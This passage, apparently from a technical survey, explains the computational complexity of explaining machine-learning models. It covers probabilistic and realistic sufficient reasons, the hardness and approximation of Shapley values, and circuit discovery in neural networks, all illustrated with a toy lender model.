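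Arenas and colleagues first reduce Clique to a problem about formulas. Given values for some of the variables, the problem is to decide whether some of those variables can be unfixed without lowering the average number of clauses that a random completion satisfies. This is NP-hard even when each clause has only two literals. They then build a tree in which the probability of output 1 equals the average share of satisfied clauses. The proof needs δ to be part of the instance, and they left open whether the problem is hard for any fixed δ below 1.

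They did settle this for minimum reasons, which are hard to find in decision trees for every fixed δ. Looking only for very short reasons probably doesn't help, because their proofs also imply that the problem is W[2]-hard when the parameter is the length of the reason. (The class W[2] contains W[1], so a W[2]-hard problem is also W[1]-hard.)

The problem is easier for trees in which any subtree shares at most a fixed number of features with the rest of the tree. An algorithm can then solve the problem for each subtree almost separately and combine the results to find a minimum reason in polynomial time. For other trees, Arenas and colleagues translate the problem into a formula for a satisfiability solver, and they report that this works on practical instances.

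The second kind is monotone, meaning that changing a feature from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. A version of the deletion algorithm finds subset-minimal reasons for any monotone model whose probabilities are easy to compute. To explain an output of 1, the algorithm can first discard every feature whose value is 0, since fixing such a feature never raises the probability of that output. Fixing more of the remaining features never lowers this probability, so ordinary deletion works on them.

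The lender's rules are monotone. For applicant 1110 and δ = 0.6, the algorithm first discards feature 4, because having a guarantor counts against refusal. The remaining three features give a probability of refusal of 1. Removing low income lowers it to ¾, and then removing high debt lowers it to 5/8. Removing the missed payment as well would lower it to 7/16, which is below δ, so the algorithm keeps that feature and returns {3}.

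A probabilistic reason can therefore be subset-minimal and still include a fact that played no part in the decision. The lender could tell this applicant that they were refused because of a missed payment, since five in eight applicants with a missed payment are refused. But this applicant has a guarantor, so the missed payment made no difference.

### Averaging over all inputs

In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues ask which properties of the probability make the search easy or hard. They write each kind of explanation as the search for a small set S of features for which v(S) is at least δ. For a local sufficient reason, v(S) is the probability that the output stays the same. For a global one, it is the average of this probability over all inputs, so the same S has to serve for all of them. Contrastive reasons also have a local and a global version, based on the probability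 that the output changes when the features in S vary.

Three properties matter:

- v is monotone if adding a feature never lowers it.
- v is submodular if a feature adds less, or at least no more, when the set is already larger.
- v is supermodular if a feature adds at least as much when the set is already larger.

The global values are monotone under any distribution. If the features are independent, the global value is also supermodular for sufficient reasons and submodular for contrastive ones. The local values have none of these properties in general, even when all inputs are equally likely.

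Averaging restores monotonicity for a yes/no classifier. Fixing the features in S divides the inputs into groups that agree on S. If a share p of a group gets the output 1, two random members of the group get the same output with probability p² + (1 − p)². Fixing another feature splits each group in two, which can never lower the average of this probability.

In the three-feature tree, fixing feature 1 lowers the local value for input 111 from 5/8 to 1/2, but the global value rises from 0.53 to 0.56 because inputs where feature 1 is 0 gain more than the others lose.

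Deletion therefore finds a subset-minimal global reason in polynomial time for decision trees with independent features. It can also do this for any model that runs in polynomial time, including a neural network, if a fixed dataset replaces the distribution, because the algorithm can compute the averages by going through the data. However, finding a subset-minimal local reason for a neural network is NP-hard even with a fixed dataset.

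Approximation guarantees are also stronger for global contrastive reasons than for global sufficient reasons. A greedy algorithm starts with the empty set and keeps adding the feature that raises v the most. For global contrastive reasons, v is submodular, so the result is longer than the shortest reason by at most a factor proportional to the logarithm of the number of data points. For global sufficient reasons, the guarantee depends on how much a feature's contribution varies with the other features in the set. Both guarantees assume that features are independent, which is unusual in real data. Debt and income, for example, tend to be related.

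Local reasons have no comparable guarantee unless P = NP, even with a single data point. Suppose the input to explain is all 0s and gets the output 0, and the data point that supplies the replacement values is all 1s. Choosing which features to replace can then produce any input. Finding even one contrastive reason therefore means finding an input with output 1, which is as hard as satisfiability.

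Solutions to the easy problem and the hard one answer different questions. A global reason can show a regulator which few questions on the form mostly determine the lender's decisions, but it doesn't show a refused applicant which of their own answers led to the refusal.

### Short reasons for most inputs

An algorithm can also explain single outputs efficiently if it may fail on some of them. *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021) gives one that only needs to run the model, not see its weights. It may fail on up to a share η of inputs, drawn uniformly at random. For the rest, it finds a probabilistic sufficient reason, which allows up to a share ε of exceptions. The length of this reason is at most polynomial in 1/ε, 1/η and the average length of the model's shortest strict reasons. The running time is polynomial in these quantities and the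 number of features.

This doesn't contradict the hardness results, which concern algorithms that must succeed on every input. Blanc and colleagues also compare the length of an input's reason with the average over all inputs, not with the shortest reason for that input. An input with an unusually short reason may therefore get a much longer one.

The algorithm adds one feature at a time, as does an earlier heuristic called Anchors. Anchors always adds the feature that most increases the estimated probability of the same output. This can work badly when features matter only in combination. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two particular features is 1, and ignores all the others. Fixing any single feature leaves the probability at ½, so the rule doesn't favor the relevant features, and Anchors may add every irrelevant feature before the two that matter.

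Blanc and colleagues choose features by noise sensitivity, which is the probability that the output changes when each feature of a random input has a small chance of being redrawn. If that chance is 10%, this model's noise sensitivity is 0.095. Fixing one of the two relevant features lowers it to 0.05, while fixing an irrelevant one has no effect. The algorithm therefore fixes a relevant feature first, at its actual value, and repeats the procedure on the remaining features. At the end it checks the resulting set by sampling and reports failure if there are too many exceptions.

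Each such sequence of choices is one path through a decision tree that approximates the whole model. The full tree may be too large to build, but explaining one input requires only one path. The guarantee on length relies on a theorem by Clifford Smyth, which implies that a model with short reasons on average has an approximating tree with short paths.

The guaranteed lengths are polynomial but enormous. Combining the bounds in the proof gives a factor of 1/(εη)²⁷, which is 10⁵⁴ if both ε and η are 0.1. The algorithm may return much shorter reasons in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The proof also requires yes/no features and uniformly random inputs. A uniformly random black-and-white image looks like static, so an algorithm could fail on every photograph and still succeed on nearly all uniformly random images.

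### Counting only realistic inputs

We can also rule out exceptions that could not occur in reality, instead of tolerating a share of all exceptions. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) gives the example of a decision tree that tells images of the digit 0 from images of the digit 1. The values of a set of pixels may guarantee the answer "0" for every image of a 0 or a 1 that shares them, yet not be a sufficient reason, because filling in the other pixels with part of a cat could change the answer.

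One approach adds a second model, a detector, which decides whether an input is realistic. A set S is then a sufficient reason if the output stays the same for every input that the detector accepts and that agrees with x on S. For example, a lender refuses applicant 0011 because of a missed payment and the lack of a guarantor. Without the detector, the only subset-minimal reason is {3, 4}. If the detector rejects every application that combines a missed payment with a guarantor, {3} is enough.

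Unlike probabilistic reasons, these reasons remain sufficient when features are added, because fixing more features can only remove counterexamples. The deletion algorithm therefore still returns a subset-minimal reason if a verifier can check each step, but each check now involves the detector as well as the classifier.

Amir and colleagues prove that explaining a classifier over realistic inputs is at least as hard as explaining the detector would be. To see why, take any network g and an input x. Let the classifier output 1 on x and 0 on every other input, which a perceptron can do, and let the detector accept an input exactly when g gives it a different output from x. Every accepted input is then a counterexample for the classifier. So S is a realistic sufficient reason for this trivial classifier exactly when it is an ordinary sufficient reason for g. (This detector rejects x itself,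 but accepting x too would change nothing, since x is never a counterexample.)

A simple classifier therefore loses its advantage when the detector is a neural network, as the following table shows for perceptrons and free binary decision diagrams.

| Question | Perceptron, all inputs | Perceptron, realistic inputs | Diagram, all inputs | Diagram, realistic inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k features alter the output? | Polynomial time | NP-complete | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
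| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many ways of changing these features alter the output? | #P-complete | #P-complete | Polynomial time | #P-complete |

This combination is likely in practice, because recognising realistic inputs is often harder than classifying them. A small tree may be enough to tell a 0 from a 1, but telling digits from everything else may take a large network.

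If the classifier is a neural network, the detector does not move any of these problems into a higher complexity class. An engineer can merge the two into one network that returns the classifier's output on inputs the detector accepts and the original output f(x) on inputs it rejects. Unrealistic inputs then never count as exceptions, and an ordinary verifier can check reasons for the merged network.

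Perceptrons don't allow this unless P = NP. Finding the smallest realistic change is already NP-complete when the classifier and the detector are both perceptrons. Suppose four features have the weights 3, 5, 6 and 9, and all of them are 0. The classifier outputs 1 if the total is at least 14, and the detector accepts an input as realistic if the total is at most 14. A realistic change alters the output only if the total is exactly 14, so the smallest one is to switch on the features with weights 5 and 9. In general, this is the NP-complete problem of finding a few numbers in a list that add up to a given target.

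All these results take the detector as given. Amir and colleagues acknowledge that good detectors are hard to obtain and that their own may only approximate what is realistic. If the detector wrongly rejects an input that does occur, a reason can fail on that input even though a verifier has confirmed the reason.

Ignoring unrealistic inputs can hide a fault in the classifier, even if a perfect detector identifies them. Wäldchen and colleagues describe a similar problem with random completions that resemble the training data. Suppose a classifier meant to recognise boats actually recognises water. If every realistic picture of a boat also shows water, fixing the boat's pixels is enough to keep the answer "boat", so the classifier looks sound. If the completions can also show a boat without water, the explanation must fix the water's pixels to keep the answer, which reveals the mistake.

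## How hard is it to compute each input's share of the credit?

Shapley values are the most common scores for how much each feature contributed to a model's output. They follow a rule that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Applied to a model, the rule divides the difference between the model's actual output and its average output among the features. Software packages label the results SHAP values, short for Shapley additive explanations.

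The rule fixes the features one by one in random order and averages each feature's effect on the expected output. Let v(S) be the expected output when the features in S are fixed. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. The first factor is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order.

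Applicant 1110 has a low income, high debt, a missed payment and a guarantor. If each free feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the missed payment changes the probability of refusal as follows.

| Features already fixed | Share of orders | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | 7/16 | 5/8 |
| Low income | 1/12 | 5/8 | 3/4 |
| High debt | 1/12 | 5/8 | 3/4 |
| Guarantor | 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
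| Two or three of the others | 1/2 | No change | No change |

The missed payment's score is therefore 1/4 × 3/16 + 2 × 1/12 × 1/8 = 13/192, or about 0.07. The same calculation gives 61/192 each for low income and high debt, and −27/192 for the guarantor, who made refusal less likely. The four scores add up to 9/16, the difference between the actual output, 1, and the average output, 7/16. The scores always add up to this difference because, in any order, the successive changes take the output from its average to its actual value.

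### What it means to remove a feature

The formula uses the expected output when some features are fixed and the rest are missing, and there are several ways to fill in the missing ones. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) compares three. Conditional scores average over the inputs that share the fixed values. Interventional scores draw the missing features from the population regardless of the fixed values. Baseline scores copy the missing features from a single reference input.

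Conditional and interventional scores are the same if the features are independent, but they can differ greatly otherwise. Suppose a model uses only an applicant's income and rejects everyone with a low one. Half the population has both a low income and high debt, and the other half has neither. For a rejected applicant, the conditional scores are 1/4 for income and 1/4 for debt, even though the model does not use debt. The interventional scores are 1/2 for income and 0 for debt, but computing them requires running the model on applicants with a low income and without high debt, who do not exist in this population.

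Baseline scores depend heavily on the reference input. These are the scores for applicant 1110 with random values and with three possible references.

| Missing features come from | Low income | High debt | Missed payment | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random inputs | 61/192 | 61/192 | 13/192 | −27/192 |
| 0000 (no problems) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0001 (only lacks a guarantor) | 5/12 | 5/12 | 5/12 | −1/4 |
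| 1111 (all four problems) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every row is a correct set of Shapley values for the same refusal. The last row has no credit to divide because the lender also refuses the reference applicant.

### As hard as averaging the output

If the features are independent, computing exact scores is exactly as hard as computing the model's expected output. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proved this for every model that runs in polynomial time.

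One direction follows because the scores add up to the actual output minus the average output. For applicant 1110, this gives an average of 1 − 9/16 = 7/16, so the lender refuses seven of the 16 possible inputs. A fast method for computing exact scores would therefore also give a fast way to count the inputs with output 1. Counting them is #P-complete for ReLU networks and even for perceptrons.

The other direction is more surprising, since the formula contains exponentially many sets. But a set's weight depends only on its size, so we can compute the score of feature i from the sums v_k, where v_k adds up the expected outputs over all sets of k other features. We need each sum twice, once with feature i set to its actual value and once with it set to the opposite value.

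To find them, fix each of the m other features at its actual value with probability t, and otherwise draw it at random as before. The features are still independent, so a method for computing expected outputs also works on this mixture. The result is

Σ tᵏ(1 − t)ᵐ⁻ᵏ v_k,

because each set of k features is the fixed one with probability tᵏ(1 − t)ᵐ⁻ᵏ. Repeating this with m + 1 different values of t gives m + 1 linear equations in the m + 1 unknown sums, and the equations have exactly one solution. For a model with 784 yes/no features, 1,568 expected outputs are enough to compute one exact score.

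By the theorem, how hard the scores are to compute depends on how hard it is to average the model's output. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the scores are easy to compute for linear regression, decision trees, and forests that add up the outputs of their trees. This rule no longer applies when the sum passes through a threshold or a curve. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that the scores are #P-hard even for logistic regression, which is a weighted sum followed by a sigmoid, and therefore also for networks of sigmoid units. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan and colleagues similarly found that scores are often easy to compute for models that output a number but #P-complete for those that output a class.

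Exact Shapley values are easy to compute for a decision tree but #P-hard for a perceptron. The difficulty is reversed for finding a shortest sufficient reason, which is NP-hard for a tree but easy for a perceptron.

If the features are not independent, conditional scores are hard to compute for almost any model. Van den Broeck and colleagues consider a model that outputs the value of one feature. Computing its scores is NP-hard if the features follow a naive Bayes distribution, in which they are independent once a single common cause is known. It is #P-hard if the distribution is given by a dataset, even though one pass through the data gives the average output. Each v(S) is also easy to compute from the data, but there are exponentially many of them.

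### Boolean circuits that are easy to score

*On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) gives a direct algorithm for a large family of Boolean circuits that includes decision trees and free binary decision diagrams. The algorithm requires that the inputs to an AND gate share no variables, so that the gate's expected value is the product of theirs. It also requires that the inputs to an OR gate are never true together, so that the gate's expected value is the sum of theirs. The algorithm works upwards from the variables and keeps a separate total at each gate for every number of fixed features. If arithmetic operations take constant time, its running time is proportional to the size of the circuit times the square of the number of features.

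The lender's rule, "(x₁ and x₂) or (x₃ and x₄)", violates the second condition because both halves are true for applicant 1111. This rule is easy to repair by changing the second half to "not (x₁ and x₂), and x₃ and x₄", but for a rule with many overlapping parts, the repaired version may be exponentially longer.

### Which version, and which shape of network?

KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP, two popular programs, typically compute interventional scores. Marzouk and colleagues show that these can be exponentially faster to compute than conditional scores if P ≠ NP. For decision trees, linear regression and tree ensembles that output a number, interventional and baseline scores take polynomial time even when the features come from a hidden Markov model, which generates them one after another from a changing hidden state, so they can depend on each other. Conditional scores for the same three types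 of model are #P-hard to compute under these distributions.

Neural networks don't benefit in the same way, because even their baseline scores are hard to compute. The proof uses weighted voting. Suppose three parties have 4, 4 and 1 votes. If a motion needs five votes, any two parties can pass it, so all three have equal power. If it needs six, the small party never affects the result, and game theorists call such a party a dummy. Deciding whether a party is a dummy is coNP-complete when there are many parties.

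A perceptron can represent such a vote, with the votes as weights and the required total as the threshold. If the input to explain is all 1s (every party votes yes) and the reference is all 0s, a party's baseline score is 0 exactly when the party is a dummy. Marzouk and colleagues adapt this argument to networks of sigmoid units and to recurrent ReLU networks, which process their inputs in sequence.

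*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) examines which features of a neural network's shape make exact scores hard to compute. It starts with tensor networks, a tool from quantum physics that represents a huge table of numbers as a combination of smaller tables. Exact scores are #P-hard to compute for tensor networks in general, but easy for tensor trains, in which the smaller tables form a chain.

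A tensor train with a single output computes that output by multiplying matrices, one for each feature, and the feature's value determines which matrix to use. Averaging the output over a feature's values only requires averaging that feature's matrices, so averaging over all 2ⁿ inputs takes only n steps. The matrices can also record how many features are fixed, which is needed for the Shapley weights. Processors can easily share the work by multiplying neighbouring matrices in pairs, then multiplying the results in pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for a chain of 1,024 matrices.

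The paper then translates binarized neural networks into tensor trains. In a binarized network, all weights and activations are +1 or −1, and each unit in effect tests whether at least R of its inputs match their target values. Exact scores are hard to compute even with one hidden layer, because such a network can represent a formula with three literals per clause. But if the width (the number of units in a layer) is at most some constant, the problem takes polynomial time, no matter how deep the network is.

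This is because, in the translation, a chain processes the features one at a time and has to store each unit's running count, and W units that count up to R have about Rᵂ possible states. With R = 10, five units have 100,000 states and a hundred units have 10¹⁰⁰. More layers add only a polynomial factor. The problem is fixed-parameter tractable when W and R are both parameters, but if only W is bounded, W remains in the exponent.

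So for binarized networks, the difficulty comes from width rather than depth. This does not hold for networks with ordinary weights, where computing the shares is already hard for a single sigmoid unit. The result is also of little use for image classifiers, whose layers are usually much wider than five units.

### Approximate scores

Arenas and colleagues show that even estimating a score to within 50% of its true value is hard. The model used earlier outputs 1 if an extra feature y is 1 or a given formula is true. For an input with y = 1, the score of y is 0 if the formula is always true, because fixing y then changes nothing, and is positive otherwise. An estimate within 50% of the true score is therefore 0 exactly when the formula is always true. A fast algorithm for such estimates could be used to decide quickly whether the formula is always true, which is a coNP-complete problem. Even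 a randomised algorithm that succeeds only three times in four cannot be fast unless randomised algorithms can solve every NP problem quickly.

The result still holds for rules like the lender's, which are lists of pairs joined by "or". Such a rule is false when every feature is 0, so checking whether it is always true is trivial, and the proof needs a different approach. Arenas and colleagues start from a graph and list every pair of vertices not joined by an edge. The rule is then false exactly when the vertices set to 1 form a clique, meaning that every two of them share an edge. With an extra feature y added as before, the score of y is a weighted count of the graph's cliques.

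The proof then replaces each vertex with r copies, all joined to each other. A clique of m vertices becomes (2ʳ − 1)ᵐ cliques, so the largest original cliques account for most of the count. Even a rough estimate of the score would be enough to tell apart a graph that has a clique of m vertices and one whose cliques all have at most m/3 vertices, a distinction that is NP-hard to make.

Just ranking the features by score is also hard. Arenas and colleagues prove that, under widely believed assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can always tell which of two features has the higher score, even for formulas without negations.

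All of this concerns error relative to the size of the score. Keeping the error below a fixed amount is much easier. An engineer can pick a random order of the features and a random applicant, copy into that applicant the actual values of the features that come before feature i, and run the network with and without the actual value of i. The difference between the two outputs is −1, 0 or 1, and its average over many repetitions approaches the Shapley value (the interventional one, if the features depend on each other). By Hoeffding's inequality, about 74,000 repetitions are enough to come within 0.01 of the true score with 95% confidence, whatever the size of the network. That is accurate enough to rank the features for applicant 1110, since the closest two different scores are 0.2 apart.

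For an image with 784 pixels, an error of 0.01 is large, because the scores add up to at most 1 and so average at most 0.0013. Reducing the error to 0.0001 takes 10,000 times as many repetitions, or about 740 million for one pixel. More features also make a large error in at least one estimate more likely. To be 95% confident that all 784 estimates are within 0.01 of the true scores, the engineer needs about 207,000 random orders. Using each order for every pixel takes 785 runs of the network per order.

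Some scores are too small for sampling to detect. Suppose the formula in the example with y has 100 variables and is false for only one assignment, the one in which every variable has the opposite of its actual value. The score of y is about 4 × 10⁻³³. No feasible number of samples could distinguish this score from 0, but the hardness proof depends on telling the two apart.

Practitioners use many refinements of sampling. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) lists several, along with methods that estimate all the scores at once by regression, the best known being KernelSHAP. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues complain in *Verified SHAP* (2026) that nobody can properly test these estimators on realistic networks. Testing them requires the exact scores, which have been available only for toy networks and other kinds of model.

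### Bounds from a verifier

Boetius and colleagues use techniques from neural network verification to compute guaranteed lower and upper bounds on a score. Their algorithm divides the sets S in the Shapley formula into groups by whether S contains certain features. For each group, it bounds the change that feature i can make, multiplies the bounds by the group's total weight, and adds up the results. If the bounds are too far apart, it splits a group in two.

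The missed payment of applicant 1110 shows how the bounds tighten. First, split the sets by whether the guarantor is already fixed, which gives each group a weight of 1/2. If it is, the missed payment changes nothing. If it isn't, the change is between 0 and 3/16. The score is therefore between 0 and 18/192. Splitting the second group by whether low income is fixed narrows this to between 8/192 and 16/192, and the true score is 13/192. (These are the best possible bounds for each group, and a verifier's may be looser.)

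If a group's definition specifies that r of s particular features are in S and the rest are not, the group's total weight is 1/((s + 1) · C(s, r)), where C(s, r) is the number of ways to choose r features out of s. The algorithm therefore never has to list the sets in a group.

With suitable bounds, the algorithm finishes immediately for a linear model, because the change is the same for every set. For a ReLU network, it can stop early if the network is close to linear within each group. In the worst case, it splits the groups until each contains a single set, which takes exponential time, as expected for a #P-hard problem.

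### Do the scores measure the right thing?

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) argues that even exact scores can mislead. It calls a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one subset-minimal sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise. For applicant 1110, only low income and high debt are relevant, yet the missed payment and the guarantor also have nonzero scores, 13/192 and −27/192.

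This is a mild case, because the relevant features still have the largest scores. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that an irrelevant feature can also outrank a relevant one. A small change to the lender's rules gives an example. Suppose an applicant with a missed payment now has to supply 20 documents instead of a guarantor, and the lender refuses the applicant if any are missing. An applicant with a low income, high debt and a missed payment supplies all 20. The lender still refuses because of the income and the debt, and the missed payment is still irrelevant. But its score is now 0.20, while low income and high debt get 0.13 each. The missed payment scores higher because almost no random applicants supply all the documents, so a missed payment nearly always leads to refusal.

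A relevant feature can also get a score of exactly 0. Consider a model that outputs x₂ if x₁ is 1, and x₃ if x₁ is 0. On the input 111, x₁ and x₂ form a subset-minimal sufficient reason. The scores of x₂ and x₃ are 3/8 and 1/8, but x₁ scores 0 even though it decides which of them counts, because its positive and negative effects cancel out. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that misleading rankings occur among Boolean functions with any number of variables, and warns that they could lead people to look in the wrong place for the causes of a prediction.

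A defender of the scores can reply that they measure a feature's average effect on the output. A missed payment does raise the probability of refusal for a random applicant, from 7/16 to 5/8 under the original rules, and the score is an average of such effects. Arenas and colleagues interpret a high positive score in this way, as a sign that the feature's value pushes the classifier strongly towards output 1. On this view the arithmetic is sound, and the mistake is to read the score as "this is why you were refused", although a refused applicant is likely to read it that way. Bassan and colleagues prefer sufficient and contrastive reasons in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, partly because earlier studies found additive scores hard to interpret or act on. Marzouk and colleagues acknowledge the critiques and say that they analyse the scores because people use them widely, without defending the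 axioms behind them.

Another reply is to keep Shapley's rule but change the quantity it divides. Switching from conditional to interventional scores does not help, because the features in these examples are independent and both versions give the same scores. Scores measured against a baseline input depend on which baseline is used. The missed payment of applicant 1110 scores 0 against a baseline of 0000, but as much as low income against a baseline of 0001.

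A more reliable fix is to set v(S) to 1 if S is a sufficient reason and 0 otherwise. Adding an irrelevant feature never turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one, so an irrelevant feature always scores 0. A relevant feature always gets a positive score, because it completes at least one subset-minimal reason. Low income and high debt now get 1/2 each, with or without the 20 documents. The scores in the three-feature example become 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6.

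But evaluating v(S) now means checking whether S is a sufficient reason, which takes a verifier instead of random samples. If features are added one at a time, in any order, exactly one of them makes the set sufficient (unless the output never changes). With 784 features, a binary search can find it with about ten verifier calls. Estimating one score to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 18,000 random orders, or about 180,000 verifier calls.

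## How hard is it to find the internal parts responsible?

Sufficient reasons and Shapley values explain the lender's decision in terms of the application form, but an engineer who has to repair the software needs to know which parts of the network produced that decision. In circuit discovery, the engineer treats the network as a graph whose nodes are single units, also called neurons, or larger blocks, and whose edges are the connections between them. The engineer then removes or overwrites parts to look for a circuit, a small subgraph that still produces the behaviour.

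The four-input network has two hidden neurons, h₁ and h₂, so there are only four candidates. The table below gives the output for four applicants when the engineer sets every removed neuron to 0.

| Hidden neurons kept | 1111 | 1110 | 0011 | 1010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| h₁ only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| h₂ only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A local circuit reproduces the network's output on one input or a given list of inputs, while a global circuit reproduces it on every input. Either neuron alone is enough for applicant 1111, so the smallest local circuit for that applicant is not unique. A global circuit needs both neurons to reproduce the decisions for all 16 possible applicants. An engineer who tested h₁ alone on applicants 1111, 1110 and 1010 would find no mistake, but it gives the wrong answer for applicant 0011.

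Zero is an arbitrary replacement value. Engineers also use a neuron's average value, or they use its value on another input, which is called patching. The choice can change which neurons the circuit must include. If the replacement values for applicant 1110 come from applicant 0000, the circuit has to include h₁. If they come from applicant 1111, the network still refuses applicant 1110 when the engineer keeps only h₂ or no neurons, because the replacement value for h₁ is also 1.

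Researchers at first searched for circuits largely by hand. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC, which resembles the deletion algorithm for sufficient reasons. ACDC works backwards from the output, replacing the value on one connection at a time with the value from a different prompt. If this changes the network's predictions by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC cuts the connection. In one test, the language model GPT-2 Small had to continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which researchers had already found by hand. But the result can depend on the threshold, the order in which connections are tested and the replacement values. On two small networks with known algorithms, ACDC recovered the circuit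 perfectly when the replacement values were zeros but performed poorly when they came from other inputs.

### Questions about circuits

ACDC tests each connection once, but a graph with 32,000 connections has 2^32,000 possible subgraphs. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) examine whether any efficient algorithm could always find the best subgraph. They define a range of questions about the neurons of a feed-forward ReLU network and classify most of them by computational complexity.

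| Question | One input | All inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit: can at most k neurons reproduce the output on their own? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Necessary circuit: can at most k neurons include a member of every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Ablation: can removing at most k neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Clamping: can fixing at most k neurons at a given value change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
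| Patching: can copying at most k neurons' values from another input produce that input's output? | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Robustness: does the output survive the removal of any k neurons from a given group? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard, in Π₂ᵖ |
| How many sufficient circuits have at most k neurons? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Find a quasi-minimal sufficient circuit | Polynomial time | Open |
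| Find a subset-minimal sufficient circuit of any size | Open | Open |

The lender's network illustrates the differences. For applicant 1111, {h₁} and {h₂} are both sufficient, so a necessary circuit has to contain both neurons, and the engineer has to remove both to change the decision. For applicant 1110, h₁ is necessary, and removing it is enough to change the decision. Applicant 1010 would be refused if the engineer clamped h₁ at 1 or copied its value from applicant 1110. (Input and output neurons belong to every circuit, so these examples leave them out.)

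In the "one input" column, patching covers a given list of inputs. In the "all inputs" column, ablation and clamping must change the output on every input.

### A clique inside a network

A reduction from Clique shows why a small sufficient circuit is hard to find even for one input. It turns a graph and a number k into a network with one input neuron. The first hidden layer has one neuron per vertex, which copies the input. The second has one neuron per edge, which computes relu(u + v − 1), where u and v are the values of its endpoints' neurons. The output is 1 if at least k(k − 1)/2 edge neurons are 1. When the input is 1, every hidden neuron is 1, and the output is also 1 if the graph has at least k(k − 1)/2 edges.

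The problem is then to decide whether there is a sufficient circuit with at most k + k(k − 1)/2 + 2 neurons. Two of these are the input and output neurons. To keep the output at 1, the circuit also needs k(k − 1)/2 edge neurons, each with both of its endpoints, so it can include at most k vertex neurons. k vertices have k(k − 1)/2 edges among them only if every two share an edge, so the circuit exists exactly when the graph has a clique of k vertices.

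For example, if the graph has edges 1–2, 1–3, 2–3 and 3–4, and k = 3, the limit is eight neurons. A circuit with vertices 1, 2 and 3 and the three edges between them fits within this limit. A circuit that uses edge 3–4 instead of 1–2 needs all four vertices, so it has nine neurons.

This proof involves a single input, so the difficulty comes from the number of ways to choose the neurons rather than from ruling out exceptions, which is the source of difficulty for sufficient reasons.

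The network in the proof always has two hidden layers, one input and one output, and the size of the circuit depends only on k, the size of the clique sought. Because Clique is W[1]-hard, the problem stays W[1]-hard even when the network's depth and the circuit's depth, width and size are all parameters. Making networks shallow or looking only for very small circuits therefore probably doesn't help in general. If the whole network is small, an algorithm can try all 2ᴺ circuits of its N neurons. This also works when the network's depth and width are both small, since together they limit N.

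Ablation is hard for a similar reason. Suppose the output is 1 whenever at least one edge neuron is 1. To change the output by removing hidden neurons, the engineer must silence every edge neuron. Removing an edge neuron is never better than removing one of its endpoints, so the smallest ablation is a smallest vertex cover. Vertex Cover is fixed-parameter tractable, but Adolfi and colleagues use a reduction from Clique to show that ablation is W[1]-hard even when the number of removed neurons is a parameter. They prove the same for clamping, and patching is W[2]-hard.

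Finding a nearly smallest set is also hard. For the first five problems in the table, Adolfi and colleagues conclude that, under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within a fixed number of neurons of the optimum, and no family of such algorithms can get within every chosen percentage of it, however small. They also rule out several kinds of algorithm that may occasionally fail. For sufficient circuits, these results leave open a looser guarantee, such as ten times the smallest size. A smallest necessary circuit is a smallest hitting set for the sufficient circuits, and no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee finding a necessary circuit within a constant factor of the smallest size unless P = NP.

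A global circuit has to agree with the network on every input, which adds a second source of difficulty. The proof of Σ₂ᵖ-hardness starts from the problem of deciding whether an OR of ANDs that is always true can be cut to k of its terms and still be always true. For example, "x₁ or not x₁ or x₂" is still always true without its last term, but no single term is enough. In the network built from the formula, each term has its own neurons, so a small circuit corresponds to a short list of terms.

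The gap between NP and Σ₂ᵖ matters in practice. An engineer can efficiently translate the search for a small local circuit into a formula for a satisfiability solver, but under standard assumptions, no such efficient translation exists for global circuits. Adolfi and colleagues also think the gap partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit matches the network on the test data but not elsewhere.

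### What is easy to find

Some useful problems can be solved in polynomial time, such as finding neurons that respond strongly to every example of a concept and weakly to every example of something else. The engineer runs the network once on each example and compares each neuron's values with a threshold. The neurons found this way correlate with the concept in the data, but the network may not use them to produce its output. Checking robustness, meaning whether the output stays the same when any of the neurons in a group are removed, is fixed-parameter tractable when the parameter is the size of the group. For a group of ten neurons and one input, 1,024 runs cover every subset that could be removed.

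Adolfi and colleagues also define a weaker kind of small circuit. A quasi-minimal circuit reproduces the output and contains at least one known breaking point, a neuron whose removal changes the output. The other neurons may be superfluous. A binary search finds such a circuit for one input:

1. Put the n neurons in any order. Removing none of them leaves the output right, and removing all of them makes it wrong.
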